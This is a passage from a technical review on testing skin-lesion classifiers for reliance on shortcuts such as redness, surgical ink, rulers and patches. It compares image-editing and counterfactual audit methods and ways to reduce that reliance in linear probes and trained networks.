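| Light skin | 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 | 1.00 | 67 | 73 |
| Dark lesion | 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.60 | 24 | 37 |

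The cap at 1 limits the increase in the skin's red value to 25%, whereas the lesion's red value doubles. The lesion lightens by 13 points and the skin by only 6, which reduces the contrast between them. The skin also loses detail, because patches with red values of 0.70 and 0.90 both end up at 1.00.

The lightening matters because melanomas tend to be darker than moles. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, found that the melanoma networks they examined gave scores 0.23 to 0.60 lower for each 10-point increase in lightness ($L^*$). That figure doesn't transfer directly to a linear probe, because they trained those networks in full and the figure refers to the average lightness of the whole picture. Still, the result suggests that doubling the red could lower a melanoma score partly by making a dark lesion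 look paler, even if the probe gave no weight to redness.

Redness within the lesion may also be partly informative, because the non-melanoma class includes vascular lesions and basal cell carcinomas, many of which are red or pink. Basal cell carcinoma makes up about 16% of the non-melanoma images in ISIC 2019, or about 640 of the 4,000 training images if those have the same mix. A probe trained on this collection could correctly learn that a pink or red lesion is less likely to be melanoma than a brown one, which is a difference in the lesions themselves and not an artefact.

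One way to check this is to train another probe with only ordinary moles in the non-melanoma class. The reaction to red should shrink or reverse if it comes mainly from pink cancers and vascular lesions, but remain if it comes from the lighting or the surrounding skin in photographs of moles.

Dreyer and colleagues themselves allow for the lesion explanation. When they retrained a classifier to rely less on redness, its main red component counted as evidence *for* melanoma. They call this valid if the component corresponds specifically to the lesion. The same condition applies to the original probe, because a component that responds to redness both inside and outside the lesion cannot show which of the two the probe relied on.

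Even an effect that came only from the background would need interpretation. According to *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), reddened skin around a lesion, the surrounding pigmentation and the local contrast can all support a diagnosis. A red cast from the lamp does not, but a probe may not reliably distinguish it from reddened skin.

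### Whether the encoder had seen the test images

WhyLesion-CLIP's pretraining images and the test photographs both came from ISIC. If the same images appear in both sets, the encoder may represent the original photographs unusually well and the altered copies less well, which would distort the comparison.

Yang and colleagues state that their pretraining images do not overlap with their evaluation datasets. Those datasets include nearly all of HAM10000, so the roughly 10,000 test candidates from that source should be new to the encoder. They also include 6,400 images from the Barcelona collection, but ISIC 2019 has 12,413 Barcelona images, so at least 6,000 of them are not in the evaluation datasets. The 2,900 or so images from the MSK collection may not be either. Some of these remaining images belong to the confounded splits that Yang and colleagues also excluded from pretraining. The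 rest could have been in the pretraining data, and *Model Card for WhyLesionCLIP* does not include a list of images that would show whether they were.

Overlap seems unlikely to have produced the main result. Earlier exposure to the original images might explain why accuracy fell after the colour change, but it doesn't readily explain why accuracy on other lesions rose by 14.7 points. Overlap could still have changed the size of the effect, and the simplest check is to repeat the measurement on HAM10000 test images alone.

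The probe's own training and test sets may also overlap. Dreyer and colleagues describe selecting images at random, so photographs of the same lesion may be in both sets, which would inflate the scores as already discussed. Attia and Mukherjee avoided this in their experiments on HAM10000 by assigning all photographs of a lesion to the same set.

### Changing the lesion and background separately

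A better test would start with an outline of each lesion, so that researchers can redden the skin without touching the lesion and vice versa. At least four altered versions of each photograph are useful:

| Change | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Add red outside the lesion only | Does the probe react to the colour of the surroundings? |
| Add red inside the lesion only | Does it react to the colour of the lesion? |
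| Lighten the picture by the same amount without changing its hue | How much of the reaction is due to lightness? |
| Shift the colour by the same amount towards green or blue | Would any unusual colour have a similar effect? |

The effects of the first two changes should also be compared with the effect of reddening the whole image. Reddening only the skin makes the lesion look less red by comparison, so it would change the score of a probe that used only the contrast between them. For such a probe, the first two changes would have opposite effects, and reddening the whole image would have nearly none. If the probe uses the skin colour itself, reddening the skin should lower the score whether or not the lesion is reddened too.

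Attia and Mukherjee ran a comparable experiment with skin tone. They kept 150 lesions fixed and replaced the skin around them with six synthetic tones, from very light to deep brown. A network trained on a balanced set of HAM10000 images changed its label in 19.8% of the image and tone combinations. For the average lesion, its estimated probability of melanoma varied by 0.25 across the six tones. For one lesion that wasn't melanoma, the probability rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the surrounding skin became darker.

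This is more direct evidence of reliance on the background than the red-channel test, although it concerns a different type of classifier and a different property. Its main weakness is that Attia and Mukherjee derived the outlines from the network's own heat maps. When they compared these with dermatologists' outlines, the area the two shared averaged only 42% of the total area they covered, so many of the altered pictures must have lost part of the lesion or kept some of the original skin.

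A simple method that separates dark regions from light ones did better, at 0.55. But it assumes that the lesion is darker than the skin, which is often wrong for the pink, lightly pigmented melanomas that matter most in a test of redness. Expert outlines are therefore better where they exist, as they do for HAM10000. An abrupt change of colour along the outline would give the encoder a new feature to react to. Blending the colours across the edge reduces this reaction, and the green or blue version helps show how much of it remains.

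### Keeping the colours realistic

Doubling the red value is a drastic change, and Dreyer and colleagues did not report how the resulting colours compare with those of real photographs. A probe might behave oddly on images unlike any a dermatoscope produces, and this behaviour would be a real property of the probe but would matter little in a clinic.

Rahman and colleagues offer a practical way to set limits. They calculated the average CIELAB colour of each real photograph and measured its distance from the centre of the whole collection, allowing for the fact that some colours vary more than others. They set the edge of the normal range at the distance that covers 99% of real photographs. They needed this check for pictures they had made with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing random noise. Around 80% of the pictures in one test fell outside the normal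 range before they corrected the colours, and between 6.6% and 13.3% did afterwards.

The correction also let them change colour alone. The average colour of the starting noise largely determined the colour of the finished picture, so they could change that average while keeping the noise pattern and the requested lesion features the same. This moved their networks' melanoma scores by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. The networks' scores on real photographs had a standard deviation between 2.1 and 3.4, so colour had a substantial effect even without extreme tints. However, these changes covered colour in general, and the method controlled red less well than the other channels.

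For real photographs, researchers could increase the red in small steps and stop when the altered pictures leave the normal colour range. A steady change in score across the steps would be more convincing evidence that the classifier relies on colour than a jump at the last step. They should also reduce the red in the same steps, and work out the normal range separately for each hospital, because a colour that is common in pictures from Barcelona may be rare in those from Vienna.

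An image can have an average colour within the normal range and still look unrealistic, so someone who knows dermoscopy should also look at the results. *Convolutional Neural Network Committees for Melanoma Classification* (2017) created artificial training images by varying colours only along the main directions in which real training images differed. A specialist then checked progressively larger changes to find when the pictures began to look unnatural.

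Multiplying one colour channel also only crudely imitates how photographs become red, because more blood in the skin, a warmer lamp and a different camera setting each change the picture differently. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) presents a method for changing skin colour along directions such as blood flow and camera white balance, with an extra step that limits unwanted colour changes in local marks such as ink and scars. If a probe's output changed with white balance but not with blood flow, that would suggest that the shortcut comes from the equipment.

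Another option is to generate the whole image by computer. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) uses rendered dermoscopic images in which researchers can set the skin's melanin content and then vary only the lighting. This gives almost perfect control, but a probe may respond differently to rendered skin than to photographs.

### Measuring the change in scores

Accuracy is a blunt measure here because it registers a change only when a score crosses the threshold. The formula at the start of this section gives a change for every picture, including those whose label stays the same. For $n$ pictures with an average change of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an approximate 95% interval for the average is

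$$m \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If 900 melanomas had an average change of −0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60, the interval would run from −0.84 to −0.76. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, so if a lesion has several, researchers should first average the changes for that lesion or resample whole lesions. They should report results separately for melanomas and other lesions, including how many predicted labels changed in each direction.

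Such a narrow interval applies only to the one trained probe. Rahman and colleagues found that retraining a network from a different random starting point changed the measured effect of adding pigmentation about as much as changing the test images did. Training a logistic regression is less random, but the result can still depend on which 4,000 non-melanoma images are in the training set. Retraining the probe on several different selections and repeating the test would show how much.

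Rahman and colleagues trained 18 networks on shuffled diagnoses to see how a classifier that has learned nothing about melanoma would react. A standard significance test still found a positive effect in 13% of the cases they examined with these networks. The test treated the generated pictures as the independent units, but the relevant comparison was between networks. The networks' score scales also differed widely, so they divided each network's effect by the standard deviation of its scores before comparing networks.

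This check takes a lot of computation with full networks but very little with linear probes, because the encoder has to process the original and altered photographs only once. Researchers can then train a thousand probes on shuffled labels and calculate each one's reaction to red from the stored embeddings. If the real probe's reaction, divided by the spread of its scores, lies far outside the range of the shuffled ones, the probe learned that reaction from the diagnoses in its training set. If it lies within the range, the encoder's general sensitivity to colour may be enough to explain it.

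## Adding, removing and replacing artefacts in images

Researchers can redden a photograph with simple arithmetic on its pixel values, but they can't add ink or a ruler that way. To test a classifier's reliance on such artefacts, they have to photograph the lesion with and without the artefact, edit an existing picture, or use a generative model to create one. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained in full on skin images, some from multimodal language models, which take in images and text and produce text, and little from linear probes.

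### Photographing the same lesion twice

The most realistic test is the 2019 ink experiment mentioned earlier. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas with and without markings in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. They also cropped the marked photographs by hand to leave out the ink. The classifier was a fully trained convolutional network that had seen more than 120,000 dermoscopic images in training and had approval as a medical device in Europe. The reported percentages work out at these counts:

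| Photographs | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Moles called melanoma (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms. The gain in sensitivity came from a single melanoma, so it could easily be chance. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which suggests that the ink mostly raised scores for melanomas and benign lesions alike. As with a red cast, a new threshold would undo much of the damage only at a clinic that marked every lesion. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the network's training images.

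The ink, skin and lighting in these pictures are all real, so the network cannot have reacted to a clumsy edit. However, the two photographs are taken at different moments, and the user may press harder the second time or hold the dermatoscope at a different angle. Either could change the score. Such differences are unlikely to explain the results for 41 moles, but they could hide or mimic the effect of a subtler artefact. Photographing some unmarked lesions twice would show how much scores vary between photographs of the same lesion.

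Cropping out the ink raised the network's specificity to 97.2%, well above the 84.1% it had on uncropped photographs of the same lesions without ink. So cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also cut away surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture. Cropping the unmarked photographs in the same way would show how much of the improvement came from those changes.

Photographed pairs are hard to collect because each one needs a patient, and melanomas are scarce. With 23 melanomas, the 95% interval for sensitivity on unmarked lesions ran from 79% to 99.2%. That is enough to detect a large increase in false alarms, but it would not be enough to test an artefact suspected of making classifiers miss melanomas, such as the orange stickers described earlier, unless the effect was very large.

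### Pasting a scale bar onto a photograph

The same group tested rulers without taking a second photograph of each lesion. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, apparently the same lesions as before. Each photograph had six versions with different scale bars and one without, making 910 images in all. The classifier was Moleanalyzer-pro, a fully trained commercial network.

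Without a bar, the network detected 20 of the 23 melanomas and raised 13 false alarms. Four of the six bars increased the false alarms to between 60 and 107. Sensitivity never rose above 22 out of 23 with any bar, so even when the network classified all 107 moles as melanomas, it missed at least one real melanoma, which must have scored lower than every mole.

Two bars significantly reduced the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing. At least two of the bars that caused false alarms had no significant effect on the AUC, so, like the ink, they seem to have mainly pushed scores up.

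A linear probe should be less vulnerable than a fully trained network to the kind of failure that produced the 0.520. If a bar shifts every embedding in roughly the same way, the order of the probe's scores barely changes, whereas a fully trained network can combine the bar with the lesion in more complicated ways. But the tests on pasted objects showed that CLIP embeddings are only approximately additive, so this prediction should be checked on the probe itself.

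Two of the bars did not significantly reduce specificity, so the presence of a pasted object alone can't explain the drop with the other four. The result also shows that "ruler" is too broad a name for the feature this network used. A test with only one bar could have found anything from no significant effect to a specificity of zero, depending on which manufacturer's bar it used.

Pasting works well for a flat scale bar but less well for objects with depth. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (*OASIS*, 2026) note that artificial hair added to a photograph doesn't interact with the light that fell on the skin. The hair may lack a proper shadow, for example, and a classifier could react to that flaw even if it would ignore real hair.

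Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration add the object to a 3D computer model of skin before rendering the picture. Their program can add a ruler, a colour calibration chart, a dark frame, hair or extra blood vessels, and it can render the same scene without them. Each high-quality image takes about two minutes on a GPU, so rendering 1,000 lesions both with and without a ruler would take about 67 hours on one GPU.

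The lesions in these images are simulated too, and they come with outlines but no diagnoses. An auditor could use the images to measure how much a ruler changes a classifier's score, but not how many melanomas a clinic would miss. Sizikova and colleagues used them to train software that outlines lesions and a model that adds or removes artefacts. Neither use shows how a melanoma classifier would respond to the artefacts.

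Even a simulator doesn't always change one feature at a time. To make blood vessels more visible, the researchers expanded the vessel network, thinned the dermis (the layer of skin that covers the vessels) and used only lighter skin tones. The resulting images tended to be brighter. Anyone using them to test whether a classifier relies on redness would need to compare each image with one of the same skin without the extra vessels, and check that brightness did not cause any change in the classifier's output.

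### Purple dots and faces without a lesion

Janizek and colleagues tested the predictions of Visual Concept Ranking on generated images instead of real photographs. They used Gemini-3 to generate close-ups of the two lightest and two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, then added four purple dots at random positions in each image. They tested OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a multimodal language model, with prompts that contained either no example images or 16 labelled ones, of which 4 were malignant.

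Without examples in the prompt, the ink dots raised the probability of the word "malignant" on both light and dark skin. With examples, they raised it only on dark skin, as the concept ranking had predicted. The researchers suggest that ink may be distributed differently across skin types in the example images.

If a model classifies images using a prompt, the results of an audit with one prompt may not hold for another. This problem doesn't apply to a linear probe, which has no prompt.

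A second set of tests, on the larger OpenFlamingo-4B, compared plain skin with skin on a face or scalp. The model assigned a significantly lower probability to "malignant" when the image showed a face or scalp. According to the paper's methods section, the generated images contained no lesions, although its discussion describes the tests as a comparison of "identical lesions" on different backgrounds.

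The tests show that the surroundings affect the model's answer when there is nothing to diagnose. When the image contains a real melanoma, the surroundings might affect the answer less or more. The output of a linear probe on an additive embedding would probably shift by a similar amount in both cases, but a multimodal language model has many layers in which lesion and background can interact. The previous section's experiment, which kept 150 lesions fixed and replaced the skin around them, is better evidence on this point, though it used a different kind of model.

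Another problem is that Janizek and colleagues tracked only the log-probability of "malignant". A language model also assigns probability to thousands of other words, so a picture of a face may make both "malignant" and "benign" less likely. The ratio of the two probabilities would show whether the output had shifted towards "benign".

### Taking artefacts out

Adding ink to clean photographs shows how it would change a model's predictions for them, while removing ink from photographs that already have it measures how far the existing predictions depend on ink in the places and amounts doctors really use.

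The first difficulty is finding the artefacts. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) annotated hair, dark corners, ink and rulers in the ISIC 2019 images. They partly automated the work for hair and rulers with a neural network, but relied on manual review and image-editing software for ink and dark corners.

Software that removes an ink mark from an image has to guess what the skin underneath looked like, and it may leave a patch that is smoother than its surroundings. If the ink touched the edge of the lesion, the software may also erase part of an irregular border. The melanoma score would then fall because a real sign of disease had gone, and an auditor would wrongly attribute the drop to the removal of the ink. One control is to fill in a patch of the same size and shape on clean skin elsewhere in the image and check whether the score changes.

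Checking an edited image by eye may not be enough to confirm that an artefact is gone. *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that dark corners contain patterns that people can't see but a network could use. If so, lightening a corner until it looks like skin could leave those patterns in place.

### Edits made by diffusion models

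A diffusion model can blend an object into an image more smoothly than pasting can. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used one to add a single kind of artefact at a time, which gave them pairs of images to compare. They worked with ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and the small dermoscopic collection PH2. The deep-learning classifiers they tested were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to other artefacts.

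A ranking of artefacts by their effect on a classifier's output depends partly on how the images were edited. A large patch changes more of the picture than a few gel bubbles do, so it may shift the output more even if the classifier gives the two features similar weight. To compare artefacts fairly, researchers would need to add each in the amounts that occur in real photographs.

Jin and Ghassemi also filtered the images by spatial frequency and found that low frequencies were essential for predicting melanoma. Low frequencies carry broad areas of colour and brightness, while high frequencies carry fine detail such as hairs and thin lines. Filtering is therefore a poor way to remove a colour cast, because it would also remove the lesion's overall colour.

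The main danger with a generative model is that it changes more than the user asked for. Rahman and colleagues measured how often this happens with their diffusion model, which generates whole dermoscopic images from settings for the seven signs in the 7-point checklist, a standard aid to melanoma diagnosis. They raised one setting at a time from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise fixed, and used a separate network to identify which signs appeared in the images.

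Only four of the seven settings raised the score for their own sign more than any other setting did, and even those had side effects. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the score for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and the score for a blue-white veil by 7.2. An auditor who assumed that this setting changed only pigmentation could attribute an effect of the veil to pigmentation.

To test whether such edits can still lead to correct conclusions, Rahman and colleagues trained networks to detect one known sign and checked whether the edits identified it. The first version of this check failed for the blue-white veil because almost no image had a clear one. They had trained the network to separate images with high veil scores from images with low ones, but the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. The network had therefore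 largely learned other signs, which the edits correctly revealed.

The researchers then matched the training images so that the intended sign was the only clear difference between the two groups. The edits then identified the right sign in all 16 networks, which covered four signs. They did so again in all 12 further networks, which covered three of those signs and used labels from a different source. So edits with side effects can still pick out the main feature a network uses. The check provides much less evidence about features with weaker effects, and in most real audits the shortcut is one of these.

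Blood vessels are the sign closest to redness, and changes to other signs can hide their effect on the melanoma score. In six fully trained networks that learned from ISIC 2020, raising the vessel setting increased the score by only 0.29 on average, but it also reduced other signs of melanoma, such as the pigment network. When Rahman and colleagues estimated the contributions separately, the vessels added between 0.40 and 1.25, and the loss of other signs subtracted between 0.12 and 0.77. These estimates are rough, because they did this analysis after seeing the main results and the changes they measured explained at most 29% of the variation in scores.

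In six networks trained on HAM10000, the same setting *lowered* the melanoma score, by 1.08 on average. This fits the MONET audit's finding that redness was associated with benign lesions in those images. The drop could also be medically justified, because the non-melanoma class includes basal cell carcinomas and vascular lesions, which are often red.

### Letting the classifier guide the edit

All the methods so far require someone to choose an artefact first. To make a counterfactual image, the researcher instead specifies a different classifier output, and a generative model searches for a realistic change to the image that produces it. People then inspect the result to identify what changed.

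In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this approach to five fully trained networks. Two came from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two came from academic projects (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and the fifth imitated the winner of the 2020 ISIC contest. The study later appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

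For each network, the researchers trained one generator on dermoscopic images from ISIC and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Training minimised a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + L_{\text{output}} + 3\,L_{\text{return}}$$

The first part penalises pictures that a second network can tell from real photographs. The second penalises pictures for which the classifier doesn't give the requested output. The third penalises changes that the generator can't reverse, which keeps the new picture close to the original. The method's inventors suggested a weight of 100 for this third part, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that the differences would be large enough for people to see.

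The generator made two versions of each original image, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which, and recorded every difference in their own words or from a list built up from earlier answers. After poor images were screened out, 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals remained for each classifier.

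Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for all five networks. It shifted the output towards melanoma in four of them, consistent with how dermatologists interpret it, but not in ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. But the dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, including texture, hair, brown spots and pinkness. Pinker skin made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant.

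The researchers then checked the result for pinkness with a simpler test. They shifted the colour of 20,260 real ISIC photographs by a fixed distance in a standard colour space, and each network's output moved in the direction the counterfactuals had indicated. DeepDerm's output dropped the most, by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepDerm, a fully trained network from another group, therefore reacted to pink in the same direction as the linear probe in the red-channel test. Scanoma reacted in the opposite direction, so classifiers do not always treat redness as evidence of a benign lesion.

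The colour shift changed the lesion as well as the background, so it doesn't show which of the two affected the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues interpret the pinkness as a change in lighting or colour balance, because it often covered the whole image in the counterfactuals.

How often a difference appears in the counterfactuals is a poor guide to how much it affects a classifier's output. Pinker skin appeared most often for the contest-style network, at 42% of pairs, but the colour shift changed DeepDerm's output most. The count also depends on what the two dermatologists notice, and they might miss a faint change in texture that has a large effect on the output. Artefacts that are rare in the chosen photographs, such as patches, may not appear at all.

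Counterfactuals also can't always separate causes that look alike. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for the contest-style network, whose training images showed only light skin. This could mean that the network gives higher scores to patients with dark skin, or that it reacts to underexposed photographs. The researchers say they can't tell which from their images, and that either would be a concern.

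### Choosing a method

| Method | Realism | Control over other changes | Cost | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing the lesion twice | Highest | Moderate, since pressure, angle and focus can vary | A patient for every pair | A change in how the user held the dermatoscope was an effect of the artefact |
| Pasting onto a real photograph | Good for flat objects, worse for hair | Very good, since all uncovered pixels stay the same | Low | One ruler design stands for all rulers |
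| Cropping or filling in | Varies with the filling | Poor for cropping, moderate for filling | Low for cropping, high if people have to outline the artefacts | The whole change in score came from removing the artefact |
| Rendering a simulated scene | Consistent light, but artificial skin and lesions | Very good for rulers, less so for blood vessels | About two minutes of GPU time per image | The error rate in patients would change by the same amount |
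| Pasting onto generated skin with no lesion | Low | Good for dots, poor for swapped backgrounds | Very low | The artefact would change the diagnosis of a real lesion |
| Diffusion edits | Varies with the generator | Often poor, and hard to check by eye | Training a generator, then low | The effect belongs only to the feature named in the edit |
| Counterfactuals guided by the classifier | Fairly good after screening | Low, since several features can change together | A week to a month of GPU time per generator, plus experts | The difference that experts notice most often has the largest effect |

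Counterfactuals take a lot of expert time. The dermatologists needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, so 192 pairs for each of five networks would take each dermatologist roughly 24 hours. But counterfactuals can reveal features that nobody thought to test, whereas pasting rulers into images only tests the effect of rulers.

Photographed and pasted pairs don't depend on the classifier, so one pass through the frozen encoder is enough to test any number of linear probes, as with colour changes. A counterfactual generator is trained against one particular classifier, so each new probe would need a new generator.

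For a probe, it makes sense to start by pasting several designs of each artefact onto a few hundred real photographs, with a plain strip of the same size as a control. Photographing the same lesion with and without the artefact is worth the expense for artefacts that change the score. The position of a pasted object matters because CLIP's usual preprocessing crops the left and right sides of HAM10000 images. A scale bar along either edge could be cropped out before the image reaches the encoder, and the probe would then seem to ignore rulers.

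## Reducing a classifier's reliance on a shortcut

The repair that takes the least work is to retrain the linear probe on altered embeddings, leaving the encoder and the photographs unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues did this to reduce reliance on redness. Other researchers change the training images, the encoder or the form of the classifier, but they have mostly tested these repairs on fully trained networks or on everyday photographs.

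### Adding random redness to the embeddings

Dreyer and colleagues first needed the direction in which redness moves an embedding. They took images of lesions other than melanoma and picked out two groups by the activation of component 2703, the main red component. Images with an activation above 2.5 formed the high-red group, and images with an activation below 1.0 formed the low-red group. The direction is the difference between the two average embeddings:

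$$u = \bar{x}_{\text{high}} - \bar{x}_{\text{low}}$$

Leaving out the melanomas matters because the two groups might otherwise have contained different shares of them. In that case, $u$ would have pointed partly from melanoma towards other lesions, and the repair would have removed signs of disease along with the redness.

They then moved each training embedding by a random amount along $u$, kept its diagnosis the same and retrained the probe:

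$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

Here $p$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ scales the shift. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an embedding moves by at most a quarter of the gap between the two groups, and is as likely to move toward more redness as toward less.

To see why this works, consider the effect on the probe's score, which changes by $\alpha(p-0.5)(w \cdot u)$. These changes average out to zero, but the loss that logistic regression minimises is curved, so a score that wobbles has a higher average loss than a score that stays put. For an image with an estimated melanoma probability of $q$, the average extra loss is approximately

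$$\frac{\alpha^2}{24}\,q(1-q)\,(w \cdot u)^2$$

The 24 comes from multiplying the variance of $p$, 1/12, by the factor of ½ in the second-order approximation. The random shifts therefore penalize $w \cdot u$, the probe's reliance on redness, but do not penalize weights perpendicular to $u$.

If going from the average low-red image to the average high-red one lowers the score by 4, then $w \cdot u = -4$. For an image with $q = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.042, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.693. Reducing the reliance to $w \cdot u = -1$ lowers the penalty to 0.003. That saving is small, but it may be enough to reduce the reliance if other features in the embedding can replace most of what redness contributed to the predictions.

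When the researchers doubled the red value in the test photographs, the repaired probe's accuracy on melanomas fell by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the original probe. The standard error of 2.0 points gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points for the smaller drop, so the repaired probe probably still relied on redness to some extent. Larger values of $\alpha$ reduced the effect of the colour change further.

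After the repair, the red component counted as evidence for melanoma. That is valid if the component responds specifically to the lesion, but its sign could also have changed only to offset other differences between the images. The high-red and low-red images probably differ in more than redness, for example in the camera or the type of lesion. The total difference between the two groups is $u = v_{\text{red}} + r$, where $r$ covers these other differences. Training pushes $w \cdot u$ towards zero, so if $w \cdot r$ is −0.3, $w \cdot v_{\text{red}}$ can settle near +0.3 to cancel it out, without the probe having learned anything new about red lesions.

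The remaining 5.1-point drop also suggests that doubling the red value changes the embedding in ways other than through the component, perhaps by making dark lesions paler. If added red affected the probe only through the component, which now favours melanoma, accuracy on melanomas should have gone up.

The repair may help or hurt the detection of pink melanomas. The original probe treated redness as evidence against melanoma, so reducing that reliance should help. However, a probe with $w \cdot u$ near zero can hardly use redness as evidence for melanoma either, unless the embedding records a pink lesion differently from pink skin. The high-red group may also contain many vascular lesions and basal cell carcinomas, in which case the penalty limits the probe's use of legitimate differences between those lesions and melanoma.

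Measuring sensitivity on lightly pigmented melanomas would show which effect is larger, but the test set contains few of them. If they make up 2–8% of its roughly 890 melanomas, there are 18 to 71. At a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points with 18 lesions and 11 with 71.

### Deleting a direction or shifting along it

As $\alpha$ grows, the penalty forces $w \cdot u$ to zero. Developers can get the same result directly by projecting the direction out of every embedding. If $\hat{u}$ is $u$ scaled to length 1, then

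$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

For a linear probe, removing the shortcut direction $u$ from the embeddings without retraining is the same as removing the part of the probe's weight vector $w$ that lies along $u$. Retraining afterwards lets the other weights adjust. The probe may then make better use of signs of disease, or it may recover the shortcut from traces that remain in other directions.

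Projection has had mixed results on skin images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes an attempt to suppress coloured band-aids in a network trained on ISIC 2019, where the band-aids were associated with ordinary moles. The attempt only partly succeeded, its results depended on the layer, and it sometimes weakened features that the researchers wanted to keep.

In the SemanticLens study, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues compared two repairs to their melanoma network. Removing the components linked to artefacts and retraining on altered images both improved performance on clean images, but only retraining significantly reduced the influence of the artefacts. This is possibly because a deep network holds the same information in many places, so the remaining neurons can still pass it on.

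Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, propose shifting the embeddings instead. They worked with BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on scientific images and captions, and classified ISIC images with text prompts. In these images, coloured patches went with benign lesions. Their method takes the text embedding of a phrase describing the patch, scales it to length 1 to get a direction $v$, and measures how far the images with patches extend along it on average. It then subtracts that average from each of those images:

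$$x' = x - \lambda v, \qquad \lambda = \text{average of } x \cdot v$$

It does the same for images without patches, using a phrase and an average for them. Projection would remove all variation along the direction, whereas this shift keeps the differences between images in the same group. The table gives accuracy in per cent, both overall and for the combination of diagnosis and patch with the lowest accuracy:

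| Method | Worst combination | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 42.2 | 70.2 |
| Projection (RoboShot, an earlier method) | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| Shift, with patches labelled in advance | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| Shift, with patches detected by BiomedCLIP | 61.1 | 71.7 |

Projection helped the worst combination but lowered overall performance by more than 10 points, while shifting helped more and barely lowered overall performance. RoboShot gets its directions from descriptions written by a language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effects of the two operations. In a theoretical model, Lu and colleagues found that projection does better than shifting only when the direction is almost exactly right, and gets worse quickly as the direction becomes less accurate.

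With a linear classifier, subtracting the same vector from the embedding of every image with a patch changes all their scores by the same amount. The method therefore amounts to using one decision threshold for images with patches and another for images without. This suits redness less well than patches, which are either present or absent, because redness varies continuously and any cut-off between "reddish" and "not reddish" would be arbitrary.

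### Breaking the link in the training data

Redness doesn't help a probe classify lesions if it is equally common in melanomas and other lesions. In the earlier example with one lesion sign and one colour feature, only 50 of the melanomas were reddish and only 50 of the other lesions weren't. Keeping 50 pictures from each of the four combinations of diagnosis and colour removes the correlation between them. Logistic regression then gives redness a weight of zero, while the lesion sign's weight stays at 1.39.

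Accuracy on the original collection falls from 90% to 80%, but it rises from 10% to 80% at the hospital where the link with colour is reversed. This method leaves 800 pictures unused. Counting each of the 100 exceptions nine times has the same effect on the weights and uses every picture, but the result then depends heavily on those 100.

Balancing the diagnoses alone doesn't stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues trained on almost equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, and their probe still relied on redness. Developers have to balance the number of images across each combination of diagnosis and artefact.

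Last-layer retraining is a version of this method for fully trained networks. Researchers freeze everything except the final linear layer and retrain that layer on balanced groups. A linear probe consists only of that layer, so applying the method to a probe means training it on balanced groups from the start.

The best evidence comes from Waterbirds, in which birds are pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Zaazou and Thomas used training sets in which 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background. An ordinary probe on CLIP embeddings was 61.6% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, and retraining on balanced groups raised this to 91.3%. The frozen embedding evidently contained enough information about the birds, but the ordinary probe had put too little weight on it. When every training bird matched its background, the ordinary probe's accuracy on the worst combination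 was 24.5%, and balancing was impossible because there were no mismatched birds to sample. The same problem rules out balancing on the confounded skin splits described earlier.

Another option is to train on images without the artefact. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) compares networks trained to distinguish moles from melanomas. Some were trained on data in which half the moles had colourful patches beside them, and others on data with no patches. When the researchers added patches to test images, the outputs of the networks trained with patches changed most, and one of these networks classified melanomas as moles. The outputs of the networks trained without patches changed little.

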